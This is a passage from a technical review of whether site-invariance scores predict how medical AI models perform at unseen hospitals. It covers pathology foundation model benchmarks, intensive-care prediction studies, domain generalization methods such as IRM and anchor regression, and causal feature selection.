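If this kind of invariance holds at the new hospital, premise 3 is nearly true. As in any pure prevalence shift, AUROC stays the same and only the predicted probabilities need correcting. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates among ill and healthy patients (10% and 5% in this example), so it cannot exceed 10% at any prevalence. A model that performed poorly at the training hospitals will still perform poorly, but developers can see that in advance.

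The argument then depends entirely on premise 2, which can fail. The grain, for example, had the same distribution within each diagnosis at three hospitals but a different one at the fourth. The limit still applies to developers who intend to match within each diagnosis but train against a site classifier that is not given the diagnosis, as Zhang and Li did.

Nobody can confirm this invariance at a hospital without labels, because unlabelled images show only the overall distribution of the features. In the earlier example, a lung shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. A new hospital has 1,000 undiagnosed patients, and 260 have a shadow. If the invariance holds, 100 of them have pneumonia, and the model misses 20. But there would also be 260 shadows if 300 patients had pneumonia and the shadow appeared in only 40% of them and 20% of the others. The model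 would then miss 180 cases.

Unlabelled images can sometimes disprove the invariance. If 90% of the new patients had a shadow, the rates could not be 80% with pneumonia and 20% without, whatever the prevalence. Having many features gives more chances to find such a contradiction, but finding none doesn't confirm the invariance. Knowing the local prevalence rules out only some possibilities. If 10% of the new patients have pneumonia, shadow rates of 80% and 20% fit the 260 shadows, but so do rates of 50% and about 23%, at which the model misses half of the cases. The hospital needs patients with known diagnoses to tell these two possibilities apart.

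## Experiments that compare invariance scores with results at unseen sites

In theory, a model can have a perfect invariance score and still fail at a new hospital. To measure how often this happens in practice, researchers need many trained models, an invariance score for each, and labelled cases from hospitals outside the training data. Few have combined all three, and their results conflict. On images of coloured digits, Wald and colleagues found that their calibration error measure predicted accuracy at an unseen site very well. On tissue images from five hospitals, Galstyan and colleagues found no relation between invariance and error. Using images from those hospitals and others, Grisi and colleagues found that an invariance score ranked 20 foundation models fairly well by how much a planted shortcut reduced their performance at unseen centres.

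Both groups used the Camelyon17 lymph-node images. In the version Galstyan and colleagues used, each image is a small patch labelled by whether it contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, one supplies the validation data and one supplies the test data. The benchmark's designers kept the share of tumour patches the same at every hospital, so differences in prevalence cannot explain a loss of accuracy.

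### Splitting the error at an unseen site

Galstyan and colleagues divide a model's error at an unseen site into four parts, which add up to the total:

- Underfitting is the model's average error at the training sites.
- Inseparability is the extra error that remains even if someone fits a new final classifier to labelled patients from the unseen site. The features themselves are then inadequate there.
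- Misalignment is the further error that comes from making one classifier serve the training and unseen sites together.
- Classifier non-invariance is the rest. A classifier that suits all the sites exists, but training didn't find it.

Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients at its training hospitals and 29% at a new one. At the new hospital, a classifier fitted to that hospital's own patients would be wrong for 12%, and one fitted to all the hospitals together would be wrong for 16%. The four parts of the 29% error are then 5, 7, 4 and 13 percentage points. The hospital could remove the last two parts, 17 points in total, by refitting the final layer on local cases, but no refitting of that layer would remove the 7 points of inseparability.

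They measure site decodability, which they call distinguishability, in three ways: among the training sites, among the training and unseen sites together, and among all these sites within each diagnosis. A developer can compute only the first before the new hospital supplies data.

Their first experiment used coloured digits, but in a different design from the earlier examples. Each site had its own randomly chosen colour for every digit, so colour identified the digit perfectly within a site but not across sites. Standard pooled training and all six alternatives tested, including CORAL, IRM and DANN, produced features that did not reveal which training site an image came from. This is probably because a network that has learned every training site's colour code can produce features that reflect only the digit. An invariance score from the training sites would therefore have been close to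 perfect, but the error at an unseen site was usually above 80%, nearly all of it from misalignment and classifier non-invariance.

The exception was a method that penalised statistical dependence between the features and the site. With a penalty of about the right strength, it made the features invariant at the unseen site too, and its error there fell to 9%, the same as at the training sites. Across models, error had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with how well the site could be decoded from the features when the unseen site was included, so invariance at the unseen site did matter, but the training sites gave no information about which models had it.

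On Camelyon17, decodability did not correlate with error at the unseen hospital, even though the measure used images from that hospital, which a developer would not have. For the models that did well, most of the error was inseparability, and it varied widely between runs of the same method that differed only in their random starting point.

The pattern during training fits poorly with the argument for invariance. Inseparability was fairly stable while the hospitals were still easy to tell apart. After the first few passes through the data, many methods made the hospitals harder to distinguish, and inseparability then began to swing widely. Galstyan and colleagues say they don't know whether the growing invariance caused the damage.

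To test whether they could avoid the damage, the researchers took a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, froze its features and trained only a final classifier. These features made the hospitals easy to tell apart.

| Model | Error at validation hospital | Error at test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pooled training from a random start | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Frozen features, standard classifier | 13.8% | 7.7% |
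| Frozen features, standard classifier without weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Frozen features, IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |

The frozen network, whose features plainly revealed the hospital, therefore had about a quarter as much error at the test hospital. Its different architecture or its earlier training on a large set of photographs could account for the gain, so the result does not show that revealing the hospital helped. It does show that low decodability isn't necessary for good performance at a new hospital.

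The table also suggests that a trial at one held-out hospital, the obvious alternative to an invariance score, may not predict performance at another. The model trained from scratch did worse at the test hospital than at the other held-out hospital, while every model with frozen features did better there. When Galstyan and colleagues compared accuracy at the two hospitals after each pass through the training data, they found almost no correlation. On the digits, the same comparison gave correlations from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the method. Successive stages of a single training run differ less than models from different developers do, so this is a hard test for any predictor.

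### How the pathology scores work

The robustness index and its successors compare a tissue patch with the patches that have the most similar features. In this invented example, the patch shows tumour and comes from hospital A. A smaller distance means more similar features.

| Nearest patches | Tissue | Hospital | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour | A | 0.10 |
| 2 | Tumour | A | 0.12 |
| 3 | Normal | A | 0.20 |
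| 4 | Tumour | B | 0.30 |
| 5 | Tumour | B | 0.32 |

The original index by de Jong and colleagues divides the number of neighbours with the same tissue type by the number from the same hospital. Here that is 4/3, or 1.33. In practice, the index adds up both counts over every patch in the dataset, using each patch's 50 nearest neighbours.

Kömen and colleagues revised the index for their benchmark, PathoROB. They discard neighbours that match on both tissue and hospital, or on neither, since these cannot show which of the two matters more. The revised index is

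SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with other tissue from the same hospital. In the example it is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. A value of 1 means that tissue always wins, and 0 that the hospital always does.

Grisi and colleagues' cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa) uses distances in place of counts:

(d<sub>OS</sub> − d<sub>SO</sub>) / (d<sub>OS</sub> + d<sub>SO</sub>).

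Each d is the average distance to the five nearest patches of that type, however far away they are. If we use only the nearest patch of each type, the margin in the example is (0.20 − 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30) = −0.20. It is negative because a normal patch from the same hospital is closer than any tumour patch from the other hospital. This patch counts in favour of biology in the revised index but in favour of the hospital in the margin. A model's overall score is the median margin over all patches.

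If all the nearest neighbours had been tumour patches from hospital A, the revised index would have left this patch out. On the Camelyon images, where Grisi and colleagues used 11 neighbours, the index left out 54 to 90% of patches, depending on the model. Two models' indices can therefore be calculated from different sets of patches.

Interpreting these indices requires a baseline, which is the value that uninformative features would have. On de Jong and colleagues' dataset, the baseline is about 1, because about 21% of patches share a given patch's cancer type and about 21% share its centre. Only one of the ten models they tested, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with 1.2, and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. For PathoROB's index, the baseline is 0.5 on the Camelyon images, which have two tissue classes and two centres. It is 0.29 on the oesophageal images, which have six classes and three centres, because there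 are more ways to have the wrong tissue and the right centre than the reverse. The index also depends on the number of neighbours, so the values in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), which uses 25, are not comparable with those from 50.

De Jong and colleagues also linked their index to actual mistakes. They used a simple classifier that relies on the most similar patches, and when it got the cancer type wrong, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, 20% would have come from the patient's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This is good evidence that hospital signatures cause errors among known centres, but it doesn't show what happens at a centre that contributed no neighbours.

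### Ranking models by their response to a planted shortcut

Grisi and colleagues tested whether invariance scores predict how easily a model picks up a shortcut. Using a method from PathoROB, they trained a simple classifier on the frozen features of each of 20 pathology foundation models. They varied how strongly hospital correlated with diagnosis in the training data, from 0, where each hospital supplied the same mix of tissue, to 1, where the hospital determined the tissue type. They kept the size of the training set and the overall share of each class and hospital constant.

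Their outcome is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses, averaged over all strengths of the shortcut. Chance accuracy is 0.50 with two classes, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 removes 35% of the above-chance accuracy, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 removes all of it. The table gives rank correlations between each score and this outcome. Positive values mean that models with better scores tended to lose less.

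| Images | CRoMa, training centres | CRoMa, unseen centres | Index, training centres | Index, unseen centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes (Camelyon) | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Four cancer types (TCGA) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

These correlations are strong, but accuracy predicted robustness much less well when Schoenpflug and colleagues recoloured slides, although changing the stain is a different test from planting a shortcut. The newer margin has little advantage over the older index for ranking models. At unseen centres, the index did about as well on two datasets and better on the third.

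The results at unseen centres should be treated with some caution. With 20 models, a rank correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.85, and several of the models are related versions from the same developer, which widens the interval further. The unseen centres were also not entirely new. On Camelyon, two of the three had digitised their slides with the same scanner model as one of the training centres. The oesophageal images came from four centres. Three supplied images for the scores and two served as unseen centres for the classifiers, so at least one centre did both.

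A larger limitation is that the outcome is relative loss of accuracy, so a model can score well and still be inaccurate at the new centre. In a smaller test on prostate biopsies, the model Prov-GigaPath had an accuracy of 0.548 at the unseen centre before any shortcut was introduced, hardly better than guessing. Its subsequent loss was 1.2% by PathoROB's original measure and 10.7% by Grisi and colleagues' measure. The second figure gives a fairer comparison with the other models, but a reader still couldn't tell from it that Prov-GigaPath was nearly useless at that centre from the start.

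The planted shortcuts were also stronger than those most hospitals' data would contain. Pneumonia prevalence differed greatly between Zech and colleagues' two training hospitals, but if the hospitals are equally large, that difference corresponds to a shortcut strength of only about 0.43. More than half of the range that Grisi and colleagues averaged over is stronger than that.

The prostate test also produced a partial exception to the ranking. Of its four models, PRISM had the best margin, 0.26, and MOOZY had a slightly negative one. But MOOZY lost less accuracy at the training centres (6.5% against 7.8%), and at the unseen centre its accuracy rose slightly while PRISM's fell. A hospital choosing between these two by margin would therefore have picked the one that lost more, though four models are too few to overturn the main result.

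### What a good score looks like

A simple classifier could identify the centre of a Camelyon image from every model's features with 91 to 100% accuracy. The accuracy was 96% for Virchow2, which shared the best median margin. A rule that rejected any model whose features could be used to identify the hospital would have rejected all 20. The small differences in accuracy were still useful, because they ranked the models almost exactly as the margin did (correlation −0.94). Accuracy was lower on the other datasets, at 48 to 79% for the four cancer types (chance is 25%) and 54 to 94% for the oesophagus (chance is 33%). The same accuracy, such as 90%, therefore means different things on different datasets.

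Grisi and colleagues included one model trained on everyday photographs as a control. On the Camelyon images, it was the hardest of all 21 models to decode, at 91.2%, so a developer who selected for low decodability alone would have chosen it. It was also the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue, at 91.9%.

Rankings by median margin were similar on the three datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. This supports a limited form of the second premise of the argument from invariance, that models that are relatively invariant across one set of hospitals tend to be relatively invariant across another. The margins themselves differed between datasets. Hibou-L, for example, had a margin of −0.44 on the lymph nodes and 0.11 on the oesophagus. Midnight-12k, which its developers trained entirely on TCGA images, ranked seventh on the lymph nodes and first on the other two datasets. Its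 lead on TCGA may partly reflect familiarity with those images, though it kept its lead on the oesophageal images after the researchers removed the TCGA cases.

A good median margin can hide a minority of patches with poor margins. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median on Camelyon, 0.20, but 12.9% of patches for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH had margins of zero or below, meaning that the biological signal did not outweigh the hospital signal. On every dataset, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin for all 20 models. If those patches belong mostly to one type of tumour, patients with that tumour bear most of the risk, and the median does not show this.

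### Losses at hospitals without a planted shortcut

Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, measured performance on unseen centres and scanners more directly. They trained classifiers on the features of ten foundation models, left out one centre or one scanner at a time, and compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which every centre appears in both training and test data. They computed no invariance scores, but seven of their models also appear in Grisi and colleagues' study, so the drops in performance on left-out centres and scanners can be compared with the margins from Camelyon.

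For models with extreme margins, the margins agreed with the results on unseen data. On BEETLE, a set of 583 breast cancer slides from five centres and seven scanner models, Virchow2 had the smallest loss in F1 both at unseen centres (6.9 points) and on unseen scanners (13.6 points). Hibou-L, which had the worst margin of all 20 models, lost the most accuracy both at unseen centres (8.8 points) and on unseen scanners (10.9 points). Phikon-v2, which also had a strongly negative margin, lost the most F1 at unseen centres (14.0 points).

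Hibou-L is the best case for using an invariance score. It was among the four best of the ten models in ordinary cross-validation, and only its margin on a different organ gave reason for concern. By contrast, UNI2-h lost the least accuracy at unseen centres, 3.6 points, even though its margin of 0.04 ranked only tenth of 20. The margin seemed better at identifying the worst models than at ordering the acceptable ones. However, this comparison draws on two papers, with a handful of models and different tissue, and some BEETLE slides may have been in some models' pre-training data.

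Akebli and Della Mea also tested the ten models on an easier task, classifying 499 colorectal slides as tumour or benign. Every model had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in cross-validation, and leaving out a centre changed it by between −0.7 and +0.2 points, so there was almost no difference in performance to predict. The ten included Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L, which had very poor invariance scores, so a model with such a score can still perform excellently at a new centre when the diagnosis is easy.

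The results also suggest that a good invariance score does not guarantee a minimum level of performance at new sites. The most dangerous confusion in BEETLE is between non-invasive and invasive tumour tissue, because it can change a patient's treatment. Virchow2 mistook non-invasive tissue for invasive in 2.8% of cases in cross-validation, 8.2% at unseen centres and 14.1% on unseen scanners. Phikon-v2's rates were higher, at 3.9%, 24.4% and 30.4%. A hospital that chose Virchow2 for its invariance would have chosen the better model, but its rate of these errors on a new scanner would still have been five times the cross-validation rate.

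### Raising the score

Changing a model's invariance and leaving the rest alone should be more informative than comparing models that differ in many ways. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They work at Waiv, which develops such models, and fine-tuned ten foundation models to ignore differences in scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved.

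The fine-tuning data included none of the five Camelyon hospitals, so this is direct evidence about whether invariance carries over to new hospitals. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features grouped the Camelyon patches largely by hospital. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the groups' agreement was 0.46 with hospital and 0.00 with tumour status. The three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, which indicates that Phikon-v2 had been detecting the scanner. After fine-tuning, agreement was 0.01 with hospital and 0.67 with tumour status. Invariance to scanners and stains learned from one set of sources can therefore extend to hospitals outside that set. The experiment doesn't address differences in patients, labels or care.

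The fine-tuned models also did better on average on three collections of diagnostic and biological tasks. The average score on one of them, Patho-Bench, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. But these collections mostly measure general usefulness, and Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a model performs a specific task under new conditions. In their figures, the index was only loosely related to Patho-Bench scores before fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 across the ten models. GenBio-PathFM, for example, had the highest index, 0.886, but ranked ninth on Patho-Bench.

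Raising the index may also make it less useful for comparing models. After a similar treatment in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the index rose for every model and the values converged towards about 0.9. Eight of Filiot and colleagues' ten fine-tuned models ended up between 0.87 and 0.92. Once most models on the market have been treated this way, a hospital will learn little from comparing their indices, although their accuracy at its site may still differ.

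Correcting features does not remove the whole loss either. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that performance still dropped across medical centres when Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation, which adjusts the images, with batch correction, which adjusts the features.

The clearest favourable result outside pathology comes from Zhang and Li, who used health records. They tested the ordinary and penalised models, plus a model they first trained to fill in masked parts of patients' records.

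| Model | Hospital identified from features | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on masked records | 78.4% | 0.861 | 0.812 |
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| Penalised for identifying the hospital | 39.7% | 0.867 | 0.842 |

The less a model's features revealed about which hospital the data came from, the better the model did at the held-out hospital. AUROC at the training hospitals put the three models in the same order, so the invariance score added nothing to the ranking. The score may have helped predict the size of the differences, since the penalised model led the ordinary one by only 0.002 at the training hospitals but by 0.023 at the held-out one, though three models and one held-out hospital are too few to tell.

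### Why the results differ

The studies that report a correlation differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Models compared | Sites used for the score | What changes at the unseen site | Relation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald and colleagues | 300 models from three training methods | Training sites | How closely colour follows the label | −0.92 between calibration error and accuracy |
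| Galstyan and colleagues, digits | Seven training methods | Training and unseen sites | The colour of each digit | 0.4 to 0.5 between decodability and error |
| Galstyan and colleagues, Camelyon17 | Seven training methods | Training and unseen sites | Natural differences between hospitals | None between decodability and error |
| Grisi and colleagues | 20 foundation models | Training sites, with some overlap | Natural differences, after a planted shortcut in training | 0.64 to 0.85 between score and retained performance |

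The spread of the models is probably part of the explanation. Grisi and colleagues compared products from many developers, with margins on Camelyon from −0.44 to 0.20. Galstyan and colleagues compared methods that all had nearly the same decodability on Camelyon17, and a score that barely varies cannot predict much. A hospital has the same problem if the models on its shortlist have similar scores. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, a correlation of 0.64 across all models shrinks to about 0.2 among models with a quarter of the spread in scores. An index may therefore help a hospital avoid Hibou-L but be of little help in choosing between Virchow2 and CONCH.

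The link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data probably matters even more. Tumour patches are equally common at every hospital in Camelyon17, so hospital information in the features does not help predict the diagnosis, and a final classifier is unlikely to rely on it. Planting a shortcut makes that information predictive. Zech and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their two training hospitals were almost perfectly identifiable from the images, but the model did much worse at the unseen hospital only when pneumonia was more common at one training hospital than at the other. Poor invariance is therefore most concerning when diagnosis and hospital were correlated in the data used to train the final classifier, which a developer can check with a table of diagnoses by hospital.

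A planted shortcut also makes it easier for the scores to predict performance, because it matches what they measure. Both the margin and the index measure whether a patch resembles other tissue from its own hospital more than the same tissue from elsewhere, and a classifier uses this resemblance when hospital and diagnosis coincide. Natural differences, such as unfamiliar scanners and patients, can degrade features in ways unrelated to the training hospitals' signatures. That was the main problem in Camelyon17, where the features of the unseen hospital's images often did not separate tumour from normal tissue. Grisi and colleagues' correlations were weaker at unseen centres than at training centres for the same reason, as they note.

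Each of these experiments compared models at a fixed set of one to four unseen sites, so the correlations measure only how well the scores rank models. Estimating how much one model's performance varies between hospitals, or the worst result a high-scoring model is likely to produce, would require dozens of unseen hospitals.

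## Whether models trained for invariance do better at new hospitals

Many researchers have trained models for invariance and compared them at unseen sites with models from standard pooled training. These comparisons are indirect evidence about invariance scores. If training for invariance doesn't improve results at new hospitals, a good score obtained that way gives a hospital little reason for confidence in the model.

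How well these models do at new hospitals is incomplete evidence about whether invariance helps, because a training method can fail to produce the invariance it aims at. IRMv1's penalty, for example, can be zero for a model that relies on shortcuts. A poor result may therefore reflect a failure of the method and leave the value of invariance untested. A good result is also ambiguous, since a penalty can help by reducing overfitting in general. The most useful studies report both how invariant the model became and how well it did at the new hospital, as Zhang and Li did for health records. Most of the studies below report only how well the model did.

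### The general benchmarks

Doubts about these methods began with everyday images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that tests many methods under the same rules on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned pooled training had a better average than the best published results, even against the best competitor on each dataset. Much of the apparent progress had come from weak baselines and from using data from the test site to choose a model's settings. Most of the gains on coloured digits disappeared when researchers chose the settings without that data.

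A second benchmark, WILDS, used datasets closer to real applications, including the Camelyon17 tissue images. Zhang and colleagues report that neither IRM nor CORAL outperformed pooled training on any of the seven WILDS datasets, and that both were more than 10 points less accurate than it on Camelyon17. Scores on such benchmarks have since risen a great deal, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) points out that stronger pre-training may explain the rise better than improved methods do.

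### Intensive care and chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on clinical data, testing pooled training against seven alternatives, including IRM, V-REx and CORAL. They tried ten random settings for each method, kept the best, and repeated the procedure five times.

One task used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. The data came from eICU, a database covering more than 200 American hospitals, with the southern states as the unseen site. The other tasks used chest X-rays, with two American collections for training and PadChest, a Spanish collection, as the unseen site. The table gives AUROC at the unseen site for models chosen using only the training sites.

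| Task | Pooled training | IRM | V-REx | CORAL | Model trained at the unseen site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia alone | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.841 |

The intensive care results can't show whether invariance helps at a different kind of hospital, because the pooled model did at least as well in the South as a model trained there. But when Zhang and colleagues strengthened the invariance penalties on this task, performance in the South got worse.

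On the X-rays there was a real loss to recover, especially for pneumonia, where CORAL recovered 0.038 of the 0.123 AUROC gap. This was the best result in the study's real-world comparisons, but the pooled model's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.053 over the five repetitions, so the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. The test was also hard for invariance, because two training sites can rule out at most one shortcut dimension by the linear count of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and pneumonia was three times as common at one site as at the other.

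### Planted shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues then added a harmful shortcut to the intensive care data, an extra feature that copied the outcome with some answers flipped. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, and for 90% in the South. A model that ignored the copy would have had an AUROC of about 0.88.

Pooled training fell to 0.305, far worse than guessing. The seven alternatives scored between 0.317 and 0.400, but all still relied on the copy. Because none of them achieved invariance, this experiment provides little evidence about its value. When the copy was less reliable during training (wrong for 20% to 40% of patients), pooled training scored 0.694 and the best alternative 0.726. When it was wrong for 40% to 60%, they scored 0.865 and 0.872.

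Changing how they chose the final model made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues had set aside another group of patients, for whom the copy was wrong half the time and therefore useless. Choosing settings by performance on this group raised pooled training's score from 0.305 to 0.678, a gain of 0.373. IRM reached 0.733, which was 0.055 higher than pooled training. However, Zhang and colleagues had designed the group to fall between the training regions and the South, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot do that.

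Variation among the training sites mattered in a similar way. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to patients' recorded weight. The noise was correlated with death in the training regions and with survival in the South. They then made the strength of this shortcut vary more among the training regions while keeping its average the same. Pooled training with no penalty improved from 0.388 to 0.556, and the best alternative improved from 0.440 to 0.655.

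The most realistic alteration was a sampling bias. Zhang and colleagues selected patients so that 80% of men and 5% of women died in the Midwest, with smaller differences in the other two training regions, while in the South 10% of men and 50% of women died. The invariance methods didn't help here. Without the patient's sex as an input, pooled training scored 0.766 and the alternatives ranged from 0.750 to 0.782. With sex included, pooled training scored 0.652 and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.657. The methods' clearest successes were therefore all on extreme shortcuts contained in a single feature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that real shortcuts are subtler and harder to isolate.

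### Four databases in three countries

A fair test needs sites where models trained elsewhere perform worse. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues found such sites by combining eICU with intensive care data from Amsterdam, Switzerland and Boston, for a total of 334,812 stays. They predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. The AUROC of a kidney injury model trained in Amsterdam fell by 0.21 on eICU.

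They then trained on three of the databases and tested on the fourth, using pooled training and five alternatives. The table summarises the results for the twelve combinations of task and unseen database. Each figure is the method's AUROC minus that of pooled training.

| Method | Average difference | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | +0.001 | +0.015 | −0.014 |
| CORAL | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.081 |
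| MLDG | −0.010 | +0.010 | −0.061 |
| V-REx | −0.038 | +0.071 | −0.148 |
| Fishr | −0.112 | +0.047 | −0.203 |

GroupDRO, the only method that did better than pooled training on average, minimises the error at whichever training site has the highest error, without requiring invariance. MLDG simulates transfer from some training sites to others. The remaining three penalise differences between sites in features (CORAL), errors (V-REx) or training gradients (Fishr), and all three did worse than pooled training on average.

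V-REx produced the largest improvement and some of the largest declines. It raised AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on the Swiss data but lowered it by between 0.054 and 0.148 on the other three databases. Most standard errors were below 0.01, so chance doesn't explain changes this large. A Swiss hospital could not have predicted its improvement from the training data.

Differences in prevalence may be one reason. Kidney injury affected 19% of stays in Amsterdam and 42% in Boston, and a model can hardly have equal average error at both without losing accuracy somewhere. Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because sepsis was about equally rare everywhere (4% to 7%) and V-REx still lost 0.039 to 0.068 in AUROC on it. The penalty may have stopped the models from fitting the training data properly. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC alone, so it isn't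 possible to tell whether the models became invariant and performed worse as a result or never became invariant.

They also show how stable performance can mislead. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in Boston, so any score based on the difference between the two would look excellent. But a model trained on Boston's own patients reached 0.824. The eICU model did much worse in Boston than a local model could, and its stable AUROC hid this because Boston's cases were easier to predict.

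Pooling the databases already helped, in that the pooled models were roughly as good at the unseen site as the best model trained on any single database, with some exceptions for kidney injury. They often overestimated risk, though. Rockenschaub and colleagues think the benefit of pooling explains why Zhang and colleagues found no loss in performance between eICU's regions, because with 208 hospitals in the database, almost any test hospital has a similar one in the training data. They acknowledge that three training databases may be too few for the specialised methods to find what is stable across hospitals. But more databases would also help pooled training, so it isn't clear that the specialised methods would ever catch up.

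### Anchor regression

The best results for invariance in intensive care come from a milder penalty. Londschien and colleagues used anchor regression, which asks only that a model's predictions not be systematically too high or too low at any training site. Let r be the difference between a patient's actual and predicted value. For each site e, with n<sub>e</sub> patients, the method minimises

Σ<sub>e</sub> n<sub>e</sub> [variance of r at e + γ · (average of r at e)²].

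With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ puts more weight on the average error at each site. In theory, for linear models, this protects against shifts that are larger than those among the training sites but in the same directions. The value of γ sets how much larger the shifts can be. Londschien and colleagues also built a version for boosted decision trees, but that version lacks this guarantee.

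They used nine databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. They trained on six, holding out each in turn, and reserved the other three, including a Chinese children's hospital, for testing because these differed most from the rest. When predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, the tree version reduced mean squared error by about 1% at four of the nine databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. Gains for the other outcomes varied, and some sites had none.

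To show what a 1% gain means in practice, the study estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. At several databases, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the model without the penalty. The children's hospital gained relatively little by this measure, because fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to match even the best model from elsewhere.

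Achieving these gains requires knowing the best γ for the new hospital, which a developer has to guess. When Londschien and colleagues chose γ by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4. This was reasonable for hospitals like the training ones but too low for the most dissimilar sites, where the penalty could have helped most. The best γ for the linear model also fell about tenfold whenever they made the model's ordinary regularisation ten times stronger. Nobody has explained this, but it suggests that the penalty and the regularisation have partly the same effect.

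Another of their results makes it less certain that invariance across hospitals produced the gain. They replaced the database in the formula with other groupings, including patients' diagnosis codes and the identity of each patient. For every grouping they tried, some γ above 1 improved the linear model's predictions of lactate at three of the databases, although a penalty on differences between individual patients has no direct connection with differences between hospitals.

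Whether the penalty matters depends on how much local data a hospital has. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes. With very few local patients, a hospital does best to use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to its own patients. With enough, it should ignore the outside data, and five of the six main databases reached this point at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Robustness to new sites is most valuable in the first regime, which for the children's hospital covered only a small range of local patient numbers.

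### A baseline near chance

The largest reported gains on eICU, which need a different kind of scrutiny, come from *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025). Hu, Wang and colleagues introduced a method called UdonCare and used it to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital. They trained on three American regions and tested on the Midwest. Ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.513, DANN 0.543, IRM 0.583 and UdonCare 0.621. A model trained on the Midwest's own patients reached 0.693.

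An AUROC of 0.513 is barely better than guessing. Almost any change to such a model is likely to help, so the comparison doesn't show that IRM would improve a working model. The low baseline is also surprising because Zhang and colleagues found no loss between eICU's regions. However, the two studies used different tasks and inputs. Zhang and colleagues predicted death from vital signs and blood tests, while Hu and colleagues used only diagnosis and treatment codes, which regions may record differently.

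Random variation doesn't explain this, because the standard deviation across five runs was under 0.001. The baseline's result in the regions that supplied its training data would help to explain it, but Hu and colleagues report only the Midwest figures. A good result in the training regions would mean that the model had learned something that didn't transfer, which is the failure invariance is meant to prevent, while a poor one would mean that it had hardly learned the task.

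UdonCare's lead is not evidence for invariance across hospitals either, because the method groups patients by diagnosis. It uses the standard hierarchy of disease codes to form the groups, then removes from the features whatever identifies the group. The runner-up, ManyDG, treats each patient as a separate site. If these comparisons are reliable, grouping patients by illness worked better than grouping them by where they were treated.

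### Models restricted to causes

Another way to seek invariance is to choose stable inputs by hand. Causes are natural candidates because, in theory, the way a disease arises should stay the same when a scanner or a hospital's routine changes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this on 16 prediction tasks using tables of data about people. For each task, they drew on research and expert advice to pick features that almost certainly cause the outcome, plus a broader set of "arguably causal" ones. They compared models restricted to each set with models that used all the features.

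Models with all the features were the most accurate in every task, both in the groups that supplied the training data and in new ones, within the margin of error. Their accuracy usually fell no further in the new group, either. Half of the tasks concerned health:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
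| Length of intensive care stay | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Lead exposure in children | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Use of health services | 218 | 129 | 20 |

Several of these comparisons are lopsided. For example, five features are unlikely to predict death as well as 7,491. The broader set is a fairer test where it leaves out many features, but for sepsis it leaves out only one.

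The strictly causal model lost less accuracy in the new group than the full model did in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and this was because it predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. The strictly causal models did much the same in seven of the 16 tasks. They were stable because they had learned almost nothing, and premise 3 of the argument from invariance has to exclude this case.

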